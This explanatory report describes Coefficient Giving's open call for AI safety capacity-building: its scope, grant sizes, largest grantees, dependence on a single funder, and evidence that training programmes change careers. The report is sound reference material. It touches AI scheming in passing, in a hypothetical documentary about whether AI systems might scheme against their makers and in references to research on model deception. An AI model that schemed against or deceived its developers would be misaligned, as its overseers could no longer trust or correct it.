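# Open Philanthropy's request for proposals on building capacity to address risks from transformative AI

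## What the call funds and how it works

*Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is a request for proposals from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when the request opened in August 2024. It funds courses, fellowships, events, groups and media that bring people into work on the dangers of advanced AI or help people already doing that work. Organizations and individuals can apply for full-time or part-time projects, and there is no deadline.

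Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has remained its main funder, and Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $4 billion with Open Philanthropy's help. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The new name accompanied a plan to advise many more donors, and the old programme areas became funds that outside donors can contribute to (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures had provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement.

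The call belongs to the funder's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, for instance from advanced AI or an engineered pandemic. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page, the team aimed to increase the number of people who try to prevent such events and to help them succeed, and was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Longtermism is the view, common in that movement, that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. The team has since narrowed its focus. Asya Bergal (2026) wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that its 11 staff now work mostly on AI and make up about a third of the funder's AI grantmaking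 capacity.

### What the two key terms cover

The call defines "transformative" AI as AI progress that changes human civilization at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on consequences and includes no test score or list of abilities. The timeframe is loose. Coefficient Giving thinks such progress is possible in "the coming decades", a phrase unchanged since 2024. The funder also plans for faster progress, since its *Navigating Transformative AI* includes, alongside capacity-building, a separate strand for new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon.

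Capacity-building, which many people in AI safety call field-building, adds people, skills, networks or public understanding to a field. Direct work is research, policy or engineering on the problem itself. For example, looking for ways to detect deception in a language model is direct work, while running a course that teaches the methods for doing so is capacity-building. Coefficient Giving speaks of society's capacity to navigate the risks, which sounds very broad. A narrower description later in the text is more useful to an applicant: more careers devoted to these problems, support for people in those careers, and shared knowledge about the work.

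### From outreach to the young to staffing a field

In a predecessor to this call, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (16 July 2021), Bergal and Claire Zabel asked for ideas that would enlarge "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". Zabel led the capacity-building team for more than five years before stepping down, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*.

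Bergal and Zabel wanted two kinds of project: programmes for promising young people, and media that would carry effective altruism and related ideas to large audiences. For the programmes, they preferred people aged 15 to 25 who were unusually gifted in something like mathematics, philosophy or debate. They had surveyed about 200 people with the potential to do good longtermist work, who on average had first met effective altruism or related ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. Their hypothetical examples included a free two-week summer school in Oxford for high-school students who had done well in academic olympiads and the like, and a $20,000 merit scholarship for undergraduates tied to a week-long course on effective altruism. Two other examples, a monthly workshop for computer science students and an open online course, included AI safety among several subjects.

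Three years later the team split this programme in two. Eli Rose and Asya Bergal announced the AI half under its current title, and a copy appeared on the forum LessWrong on 14 August 2024. In 2021 the team had looked for gifted teenagers and students, hoping that some of them would end up in AI alignment or biosecurity. In 2024 it started from the AI problem and asked who was missing, and its examples included law students, economists, software engineers and mid-career professionals in London. The programme kept some ties to effective altruism, although the new text uses the term only in the name of the companion programme. The same team makes the grants, and Bergal counts the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organization 80,000 Hours among its biggest grantees.

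The other half of the split is Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics*. It covers biosecurity, forecasting, effective altruism and the use of AI to help people reason better. Past grantees include the Effective Altruism Global conferences and Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk.

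The two successors do not cover everything the 2021 call did. The companion covers only programmes and events, and the AI call covers media only when the subject is AI. A podcast about longtermism in general would have fitted the 2021 call well but seems to fit neither successor. The team keeps a general application form for such projects.

### Aims, fields and categories

Coefficient Giving's call has three aims. The first is to help new people, including those from outside computer science, start working on the risks of transformative AI. The second is to support people already in the field, for example through events where they get to know one another. The third is to contribute to public discussion of the "positive and negative" effects transformative AI might have.

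The fields that the funder wants to staff are, in its own order:

- technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend
- model evaluation and forecasting, meaning tests of what current systems can do and estimates of what later ones will
- AI governance and policy
- information security, which for AI companies includes keeping their models from thieves
- the economics of AI

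The list is explicitly open-ended. Coefficient Giving picks out two areas on it where training programmes may be neglected relative to technical alignment, for which it had already funded several programmes. These are compute governance (oversight of the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs) and information security for the most advanced models. The funder gives no figures for this tentative judgement and has not revised it since August 2024, so an applicant in late 2026 should probably treat it as a hint.

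Projects fall into five categories. For each one, the table lists an organization or project that the funder names and one of the funder's hypothetical examples.

| Category | Named example | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and mentorship | MATS, a research and seminar programme in Berkeley (past grantee) | A two-week bootcamp for beginners in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers |
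| Events | FAR.AI's 2023 alignment workshop in New Orleans (past grantee) | A retreat for law students interested in AI risk |
| Groups | AI Safety Tokyo (an illustration of a local group) | A reading group for machine-learning engineers in New York |
| Resources, media and communications | None | A documentary series on whether powerful AI systems might scheme against their makers |
| Other | Career advice of the kind that 80,000 Hours and Successif offer | None, though online discussion platforms and shared workspaces count |

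Training and mentorship has the longest record of any category. Besides MATS, its past grantees are BlueDot, which teaches online courses on AI safety and governance, and ML4Good, which runs in-person bootcamps. Fellowships, internships, residencies and courses all qualify if they teach something relevant, connect newcomers to people in the field or lead to job opportunities.

For events the funder is more particular. It has a special interest in gatherings that

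- put experienced professionals in a room with people who might join them
- draw a new audience into the discussion
- give some line of work its first meeting point
- bring together groups that see AI differently

Coefficient Giving's example of the last of these is a conference for academics and practitioners from both AI safety and AI ethics. It wrote in 2024 that it had not historically funded many events of this type, but that statement is now dated. By March 2026, Bergal listed FAR.AI's events among the team's largest grantees and mentioned that the team had funded the Curve, another AI event.

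Groups are regular meetups, online or in person, organized around a place, a profession or another shared interest. The funder has seen them hold discussions, run events and take on learning projects together. They are the cheapest type of project on the list to start, and the one where applicants are most likely to be affected by the rule about universities, described below.

Coefficient Giving wants media projects to offer "thoughtful evidence-based discussion". In its hypothetical examples, a documentary on scheming AI would have to include good arguments both for and against the possibility, and a book on the world before, during and after transformative AI should not dwell only on the bad scenarios. The tone can be light, and a project can either go deep on a thinly covered topic or bring a familiar one to a new audience. Media projects may face a higher bar than the others because,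 in Bergal's experience, content usually has to be exceptionally polished to do a lot of good, while a programme or event does not.

The "other" category covers nearly anything else that fits the narrower definition of capacity-building. The categories seem intended more to give applicants ideas than to sort their proposals. Bergal urges applicants to form their own views of what might work and not to rely too heavily on what the team has funded before.

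### Where the boundaries run

The main exclusion is direct work, which the funder calls "object-level" work. Suppose a university lab studies deception in language models and wants two more years of salaries and computing time. Coefficient Giving says it is unlikely to provide general funding for an academic lab's research through this call. A summer fellowship at the same lab, in which eight newcomers study deception under the lab's researchers, would be in scope. The experiments might be much the same, but the fellowship would serve the call's purpose by training eight people who can do such research and may continue doing it.

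Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the line between direct work and capacity building is fuzzy, and it expects many grants to include both. MATS, for example, is itself a research programme. Applicants who are unsure which category their project fits can write to the team first or simply apply, and the funder generally advises applying when in doubt.

The call covers groups such as a weekly meetup for mid-career professionals in London, one of its hypothetical examples. It excludes a student group at a London university, even one with the same reading list, because university groups have to apply through a separate page. The link to that page now leads to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*, which has been closed since 22 July 2025. That page directs AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that builds up the AI safety field, and effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective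 Altruism. An organization with full-time staff that runs activities for students can still apply to Coefficient Giving through the general form.

Student groups previously asked Open Philanthropy for funding, commonly $2,000 to $10,000 a year, and staff aimed to review each request within six weeks. Kairos replaced this with the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives a new group $500 at the start, then more money based on a budget that the organizers draw up with a mentor. Groups that need funds but no mentor can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant at any time of year. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as before, and it gets money from Coefficient Giving, so the change is mostly in who reviews applications.

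Open Philanthropy's main AI call does not accept student groups, although the team still values them highly. When it handed its student-group programme to Kairos, Open Philanthropy wrote that it still thought the organizers were doing extremely impactful work, that it likes to pass its small-grant programmes to others where it can, and that Kairos could give organizers more active support. In 2026, Bergal called university groups and workshops for young people "extremely neglected relative to their historic impact".

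Some projects fit both the capacity-building call and another team's call. The general rule is that applicants should choose the other team's call, though staff may move an application and will tell the applicant if they do. AI governance projects are the usual example, but Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on that subject closed in January 2026. A fellowship for people entering AI policy can still apply through the capacity-building call, which lists governance among its fields. A policy institute seeking money for its own analysis will find it harder to get funding, because that is direct work rather than capacity building.

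Overlap with the companion programme matters much less. Coefficient Giving prefers to receive AI projects through the AI call but says the choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. A person who wants to retrain, rather than run a programme that trains others, can apply separately for career development and transition funding. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* lists this option, which can cover graduate study and professional training.

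### From form to decision

Applicants fill in an online form about themselves, their organization if they have one, and the activities they want funded. Staff may ask follow-up questions. The team assesses proposals as they arrive. Applicants who need a faster decision can say so on the form, but Coefficient Giving does not promise to meet their date.

The call has no minimum or maximum grant size, and funding ranges from small grants for individuals to multi-year support for organizations. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science faculty, gives Coefficient Giving's average grant as around $300,000 and warns that sizes vary widely. That figure seems to cover the funder's grants in general, so it is a poor guide to how much a reading group or bootcamp should request. Academics may also face an extra step, as researchers at Santa Cruz had to notify the university's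 foundation office before applying and meet its internal deadlines.

Coefficient Giving has not published a scoring scheme either. The closest thing is a general account of its method from the time of the name change. When a goal is too hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less helpful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking opportunities against each other. For a training programme, a natural intermediate goal would be the number of participants who go on to work in the field, but applicants have to infer that themselves.

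The expected wait for a decision has grown. In 2021 Bergal and Zabel intended to answer everyone within two months. In 2024 Rose and Bergal expected to make most decisions within 8 weeks, and Open Philanthropy still had that figure on its website in September 2025. By March 2026, when UC Santa Cruz circulated its notice, the figure was three months. The change came between those two dates, around the time of the new name, and the funder does not explain it in the call. The companion programme now has the same three-month figure. All these figures are expectations for most applications, provided the applicant replies promptly to questions.

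Waiting five more weeks for an answer makes planning harder for people who run scheduled events. An organizer who needs an answer by 1 April to book a venue for a summer bootcamp could once apply in early February, but now needs to apply by 1 January to be safe.

Otherwise the text has barely changed in two years. ML4Good's bootcamps, described as "in Europe" in 2024, are now described as "around the world", and the funder has updated its name and email address. The aims, fields and hypothetical examples are all the same, as are the references to university and governance programmes that have since closed.

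The call was still open in August 2026, until further notice. The funder says in *Apply for Funding* that it finds most of its opportunities through its own research, so applying to an open call is not the usual way to get its money. People who want to do capacity-building work but have no project yet can fill in a short expression-of-interest form that Bergal published in March 2026. The team contacts them if it knows of something suitable, but Bergal warned that most people should not expect a reply.

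## How much money is given and who receives it

Coefficient Giving has not published a total for this call. The closest figure is for the capacity-building team, which runs it. Asya Bergal wrote in March 2026 that the team, which then had 11 staff, gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments for a wider portfolio that spans technical AI safety, security and field-building. These were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March 2026, chief executive Alexander Berger had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some staff would be busy helping to start organizations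 that could only absorb large sums later.

Berger also writes in his letter that Coefficient Giving directed $1 billion in 2025 to all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. This figure is easy to confuse with the one for 2026.

### Why the totals do not fit together

Nobody outside the funder can know whether field-building receives 43% of the AI money, the figure given by dividing the team's $150 million by the portfolio's $351 million, because the team works mostly but not only on AI. Its director, Eli Rose, is also the staff contact for Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. That fund has given more than $400 million. A grant for an effective altruism conference could therefore count towards the team's total without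 being part of the AI portfolio.

According to Berger's letter, technical AI safety grants totaled $157 million in 2025. Adding the team's $150 million makes $307 million, which would leave $44 million of the portfolio for security. That figure is plausible, but it assumes that all the team's grants were for AI, and Bergal's description suggests that some were not. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a comparison of grantmakers for people seeking money or jobs, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving in 2025 at $400 million, based on 226 public grants from the AI fund and the Opportunities fund together.

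None of these totals shows how much went to people who answered the open call. Before the name change, Open Philanthropy listed several other ways to get money from the team, such as grants for developing university courses. The team also renews grants to organizations it has supported for years. By the time of the name change, it had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, an average of roughly $380,000, though a few very large awards raise that average.

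### The largest grantees

Bergal names eight of the team's biggest grantees, along with "a bunch of university groups". Two of the eight are long-standing effective altruism organizations: the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

The table covers the other six. Most amounts come from the funder's records, such as Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The amount for Tarbell comes from Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Trace, a public database of AI safety grants.

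| Grantee | What it does | Grants on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors | $3.4 million, June 2024 (two grants) | Open Philanthropy |
| Constellation | Hosts AI safety organizations in Berkeley and runs fellowships | $16.75 million, before the 2025 name change | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot Impact | Teaches online courses on AI safety and governance | $25.6 million, June 2025 | Good Ventures |
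| LISA (London Initiative for Safe AI) | Runs an AI safety research centre in London | $1.6 million, 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI's events | Bring AI safety researchers together at workshops | $6.65 million for field-building, April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI | $23.1 million in five grants, 2022–26 | Manifund |

Some of these organizations began with far less. MATS got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. LISA's 2025 grant was more than double an earlier one, which Open Philanthropy valued at about $739,000.

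A first-time applicant can learn more from the smaller awards than from BlueDot's $25.6 million, because the smaller projects look much more like the call's hypothetical examples. In the spring of 2025, Good Ventures gave $954,911 for ML4Good's bootcamps, $326,630 for an AI safety conference run by Epistea and $244,728 for a fellowship programme at the University of Chicago. AI Safety Argentina received $77,000 for research scholarships, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database.

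### Kairos and the use of an intermediary

The team also funds organizations that pass some of the money on to others. Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building so far. That averages $25 million a year, about a sixth of what the whole team gave in 2025.

Kairos started in mid-2024 and had three staff in January 2026. It had grown to 12 by the time of the announcement and aimed to have 18 by the end of the year. Its Pathfinder programme for student groups grew from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos also took over SPAR, a remote programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. It also planned to run six in-person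 workshops for about 30 people each between June and November 2026.

The arrangement appeals to Coefficient Giving because its staff investigate one large grant, and Kairos then chooses among thousands of students and would-be researchers. In the letter, Berger is less enthusiastic about such arrangements in general, arguing that moving grantmakers from the funder's payroll to a grantee's does not necessarily save much. But besides making grant decisions, Kairos trains mentors' students and advises group organizers. Some of the new money will pay for regional organizers and for research managers who support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

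However, the arrangement does little to decentralize strategic judgment. Kairos thanks Bergal and the capacity-building team for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its new plans. Student groups now apply to Kairos, but Coefficient Giving still provides most of the money and some of the thinking.

### Tarbell and dependence on one funder

Tarbell depends even more clearly on Coefficient Giving, which supplied 89% of the $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell that Manifund has recorded since 2022, across 17 grants. The ten other funders together gave $2.9 million, including $2.1 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Trace relies on public sources, so private gifts could make Coefficient Giving's true share somewhat lower, but only very large gifts would reduce it substantially.

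Tarbell has sought funding from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, praised Tarbell's reporters but disliked the effort that went into finding "non-OP dollars", calling it a sort of tragedy of the commons. This is presumably because a small donor's money does less good if it replaces a grant Open Philanthropy would have made anyway. That reasoning makes sense for the field as a whole, but relying on Open Philanthropy leaves Tarbell vulnerable if the funder changes its mind. A journalism organization also has reason to want several funders, since readers may wonder who pays for the coverage.

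In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026), who advises major donors, argues against relying on one funder. Lewars considers a grantee too dependent if no other funder could take over as its main supporter. Tarbell seems to be in this position. According to Lewars, one programme officer's uncertain judgment can then nearly decide whether an organization survives, and grantees start to guess what the funder would like. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A funder can also collapse suddenly, as happened with the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a failed cryptocurrency exchange.

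Lewars wants a handful of other large funders but does not want Coefficient Giving to shrink. The proposal has real drawbacks. New funders might poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, or two funders might unknowingly pay for the same thing. The most serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer and is more likely to find one if there are more independent funders. Lewars replies that a few large funders who talk to each other would mostly avoid this problem, whereas a lone funder has no peer to dissuade it from a mistake. Lewars discloses running a donor advisory firm and a fund that could benefit from such a change. The argument about dependence seems strong when judged against Tarbell's accounts, but the claim that several funders would choose better is harder to check.

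New donors are arriving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money from the listed AI safety funders in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026, even though its own giving will more than double. Its share falls mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, could go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation could go from nothing to $250 million. These numbers are often guesses and count some money twice. The OpenAI Foundation's AI work focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people, so little of its money may go to courses and fellowships.

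Much more money could follow if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger has projected that AI wealth would then add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That figure covers all causes, and AI safety would get only a part. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. Organizations like Tarbell might have more funders to choose from, but a fall in AI shares could hurt many of those funders at once.

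### Waiting for applications or looking for founders

Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than money does. Julian Hazell, who worked on its AI governance team until early 2026, guessed that only 30 to 60 full-time staff in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he calls this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. The funder bulletin counts 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving alone, probably because it includes people in other roles and reflects later hiring. Even at the higher number, each person is responsible for many millions of dollars a year.

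In what Hazell calls passive grantmaking, grantmakers investigate the proposals they receive, often suggest changes to the plan or budget, and recommend the good ones. In active grantmaking, they look for a project that nobody is doing, write it up and try to persuade someone to lead it. Active grantmaking takes far more work per dollar at the start, according to Berger's letter, but can produce organizations that later use much larger sums well.

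Hazell regularly saw proposals that might well have deserved funding get turned down or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. Promising ideas for new organizations went unexplored for the same reason.

Coefficient Giving closed its open call on AI governance on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. It still expected its total giving to AI governance to grow that year.

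In September 2026 the funder, Coefficient Giving, issued *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Anyone can respond. Unlike the capacity-building call, it is meant to find founders for large efforts on problems that nobody, in Coefficient Giving's view, is currently responsible for. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable people now work at the leading AI companies. It had already approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

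Such projects can be funded quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Applicants to the capacity-building call should expect to wait up to three months, though few of them have a Fields Medal, as Tsimerman does. Coefficient Giving has also simplified its process more widely, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

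Open calls can also give out large sums quickly. In early 2025, the technical AI safety team published a detailed call for research in specific areas and sped up its approval process. According to Berger's letter, these changes helped the team more than triple its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. The capacity-building call is much less specific, which leaves room for unexpected ideas but probably makes proposals harder to compare.

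The rise to $1 billion is therefore less encouraging for applicants than it sounds. Much of the new money goes to very large grants, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones". Applicants compete for a small team's time as well as its money, so a rejection may be weak evidence of a project's quality. A clear plan and budget should help because they take less time to assess. Someone who needs only a small sum could also apply to BlueDot, which began making its own small, fast grants in 2026.

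The call could also close. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the AI governance form open indefinitely too, as long as it had enough staff to read the submissions.

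## Evidence that the funded programmes change careers

The main justification for capacity-building, the multiplier argument, is that bringing another able person into a field can be worth more than spending the same hours on direct work. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work with spending it on getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. The second nearly doubles a person's lifetime impact.

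Suppose someone with 40 working years ahead gives up one of them to try to recruit a friend who also has 40 years left. If it works, the field gets 79 years of work instead of 40. But the attempt may fail, and the friend may be less good at the work. Let p be the chance of changing the friend's career, and q the value of the friend's work relative to the recruiter's. Recruiting is the better choice if p × q × 40 is greater than 1, or p × q is greater than 2.5%. A one-in-ten chance of recruiting someone half as good gives 5%, which is enough. If each of them had only four useful years left, the threshold would be 25% and the same attempt would be a mistake.

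The recruiter's own ability matters because a brilliant researcher gives up more in that year, and most recruits will be less able. Bergal assumes the recruit is as talented as the recruiter, which is reasonable for a friend but much less so for the hundredth participant in an online course. The argument also gives no value to what the recruit would have done otherwise. A commenter on the essay objected to this on behalf of people with long experience in fields like public health, who seem to feel pressure to switch to AI.

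Most of Bergal's evidence concerns p. Bergal argues that some fairly easy programmes reliably change what people work on, although one might expect careers to be too chaotic to steer.

She relies on judgment to estimate the value of direct work, and admits that she has no rigorous method for comparing it with capacity building. Her boldest claim is that many marginal hires at organizations such as Apollo, METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams (roughly, the people those organizations would miss least) could found or help lead a capacity-building organization and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but he did not know how many could. In 2021 she thought the capacity-building team had several times as much impact as technical grantmaking, perhaps ten times, but she now sees much better opportunities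 in technical work than there were then.

### What an added career costs

Suppose a hypothetical programme costs $2 million and has 100 participants, 40 of whom go on to work in AI safety. Some of the 40 would have entered the field anyway, so the cost per added worker is higher than $50,000 ($2 million divided by 40). If a quarter of them entered because of the programme, it added ten careers at $200,000 each, but if only one in twenty did, it added two at $1 million each. The headline result, "40% of participants now work in AI safety", is the same in both cases.

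The programme might also add nobody to the field but get all 40 people into it six months sooner. That would be 20 extra years of work for $2 million, or $100,000 per extra year. Whether this is better than adding careers depends on how long the added careers last.

| What the programme did | Cost per added year of work, if careers last 20 years | Cost per added year, if only the next 3 years matter |
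|---|---|---|
| Added 10 careers | $10,000 | $67,000 |
| Added 2 careers | $50,000 | $333,000 |
| Brought 40 people in six months sooner | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Over 20 years, a programme that brings in even two people who would never have entered the field costs less per year of work than one that helps 40 people enter sooner, but over three years it costs more than three times as much. A funder who expects transformative AI soon should therefore care more about how quickly people enter the field, and a programme can be good value even if nearly all its alumni would have entered eventually.

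The number of jobs can also limit the benefit. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. If half of the ten added people took jobs that equally good applicants would have got, the cost per added career doubles to $400,000. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked at 17 training programmes and found nothing published on whether equally good people would have filled the jobs.

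### Asking people how they got there

The capacity-building team has twice surveyed people about what shaped their careers. The first survey ran in autumn 2020, and Bergal and Zabel drew on it in their 2021 call. The team invited 242 people who worked on, or were interested in, AI risk, biosecurity and related problems, and 217 replied. The funder and its advisers picked people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about, which Rose acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Respondents got $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

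The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then chose the four most important factors. The instructions told them not to limit themselves to effective altruism, so they could list a supportive family or an altruistic temperament as well as a conference. Rose reports that about 38% of the 867 answers named specific people, organizations, written works or discussion platforms. Between 45% and 50% had a clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas.

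When survey respondents rated 34 named influences, the best scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, the team had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. The more even results are mildly encouraging for an open call, which makes more sense if many different projects can help.

In 2023 the team ran a similar survey. Its published results cover 329 people, including staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Respondents again named their top four influences without a list to choose from. According to Bergal, 60% named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and the Effective Altruism Global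 and EAGx conferences at 12%. EAGx conferences are smaller events that local organizers run with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was named by 11%.

These numbers are high for an unprompted question. So many people would be unlikely to name a student group or a careers charity if it had made no difference to them. But there are several reasons not to read the 60% as a success rate.

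The most important limitation is that everyone in the survey was already in the field or close to it. The 82 people who named a university group are success cases, and nobody counted the students who came to a few meetings and then went into other careers. To estimate cost per added career, a funder has to start with everyone who joined a programme and see where they ended up, whereas the surveys start with people who are already in or near the field. Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*, includes the same warning about the 2020 results, that they are "primarily data about success stories". Those results also contain little about people whom the programmes put off.

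Respondents also had to judge what caused changes in their own lives, which is difficult even for honest people. They knew that a major funder of the field was asking, and the 2020 survey was not anonymous to that funder. Bergal says the team found some of the 2023 respondents through capacity-building organizations, which would raise the 60% figure. The team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data but has not published a corrected figure.

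In the 2020 data, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received the vast majority of the credit that respondents gave to groups at 15 leading universities, and Rose singled out MIT as a place where a group could have done much more. Yet judging by Rose's figures on where people had studied, MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to end up among the respondents. MIT may have more of the technically minded students whom the field attracts. The numbers are also small, since 7% of 217 is about 15 people, and other programmes may have reached them. Still, MIT supplied people at a high rate without a very influential group, as one would expect if many of them find the field by other routes.

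The 2023 survey is also old for this purpose. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and the online AI Safety Fundamentals course were both new. Only six people named MATS and five named the course, about 2% in each case. These low figures are only weak evidence against the two programmes, but the survey can't be used to justify their recent grants either. Its strongest results are for student groups, which the call no longer funds directly, and for organizations with roots in effective altruism. Bergal thinks people now more often come to AI safety directly, rather than through effective altruism.

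### Nine career stories

Bergal also asked people whose work she considers valuable how they came to do it. The essay includes nine of their stories, most of them summarised by the AI model Claude, and she says she cherry-picked them to some extent. Two of the nine, Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer, work for Coefficient Giving. Ryan Kidd directs MATS, Aric Floyd presents videos for 80,000 Hours, and Rachel Weinberg founded the Curve, so five of the nine have worked for the funder or something it funds. These people know the field well, but they have reasons to think well of the programmes that led them there.

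Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. That concrete alternative makes Nanda's account one of the more convincing. A call with 80,000 Hours had helped by making AI safety seem like something to explore without first being certain about it, but it was one of several influences, including a summer programme, the Cambridge effective altruism group and three internships. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and one such organization could justify many unproductive fellowships.

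Other stories are closer to the six-month case. Brewer guesses that having people around at Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped things up by "like six months or something". Julian Hazell, who also contributed a comment to the essay, would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway, but says that a career grant and a fellowship got him there much faster.

The stories also show how easily several programmes can claim credit for the same career. Brewer read 80,000 Hours, joined the Oxford group, did a summer fellowship at ERA in Cambridge and then another at the Centre for the Governance of AI. If each of the four counts Brewer as a success and divides only its own costs by its own successes, all four will look cheaper than they are. Adam Kaufman of Redwood credits the Harvard AI safety group and MATS, but also a conversation with Shlegeris at a retreat. Such a conversation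 would be hard to budget for, even though someone paid for the retreat.

### Following the participants

Some programmes have tracked everyone they admitted, which the surveys could not do. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the 342 of 450 applicants who were offered a place on that year's course. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. It later searched for their online profiles and counted 123 working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

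Of the 105, 85 already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot argues that the course mainly helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. At about £440 per student, the course cost roughly £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even if the course changed only two careers, the cost would be £75,000 per career, far less than in the invented example.

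The result is impressive if it holds up. But interest in AI grew sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some of the 20 might have moved into the field anyway. BlueDot could have checked this by looking up the 108 applicants who got no offer, using the same public profiles. BlueDot now has more than 10,000 alumni, but its website gives less detail. BlueDot says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could find no definition of such a role and no count of the graduates behind the percentage.

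MATS publishes more about its outcomes. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% of alumni said that the programme sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but those answers cover a wide range of probabilities. Fewer than half of the alumni responded. Thomas-Walters also noted that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Such keen participants are probably the most likely to have found another way into the field.

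A later analysis by MATS (2026) covers 123 responses to a survey from the third quarter of 2025. In every cohort it lists, at least 83% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organization. MATS treats this as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. The reasons respondents gave for MATS's effect are more informative. Better research skills had 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30 and a mentor's reference 21. A stronger résumé may only help someone get a job ahead of another applicant, without making them better at it as a new skill would. Employers benefit from knowing whom to hire, but that benefit is smaller than the benefit of an added researcher.

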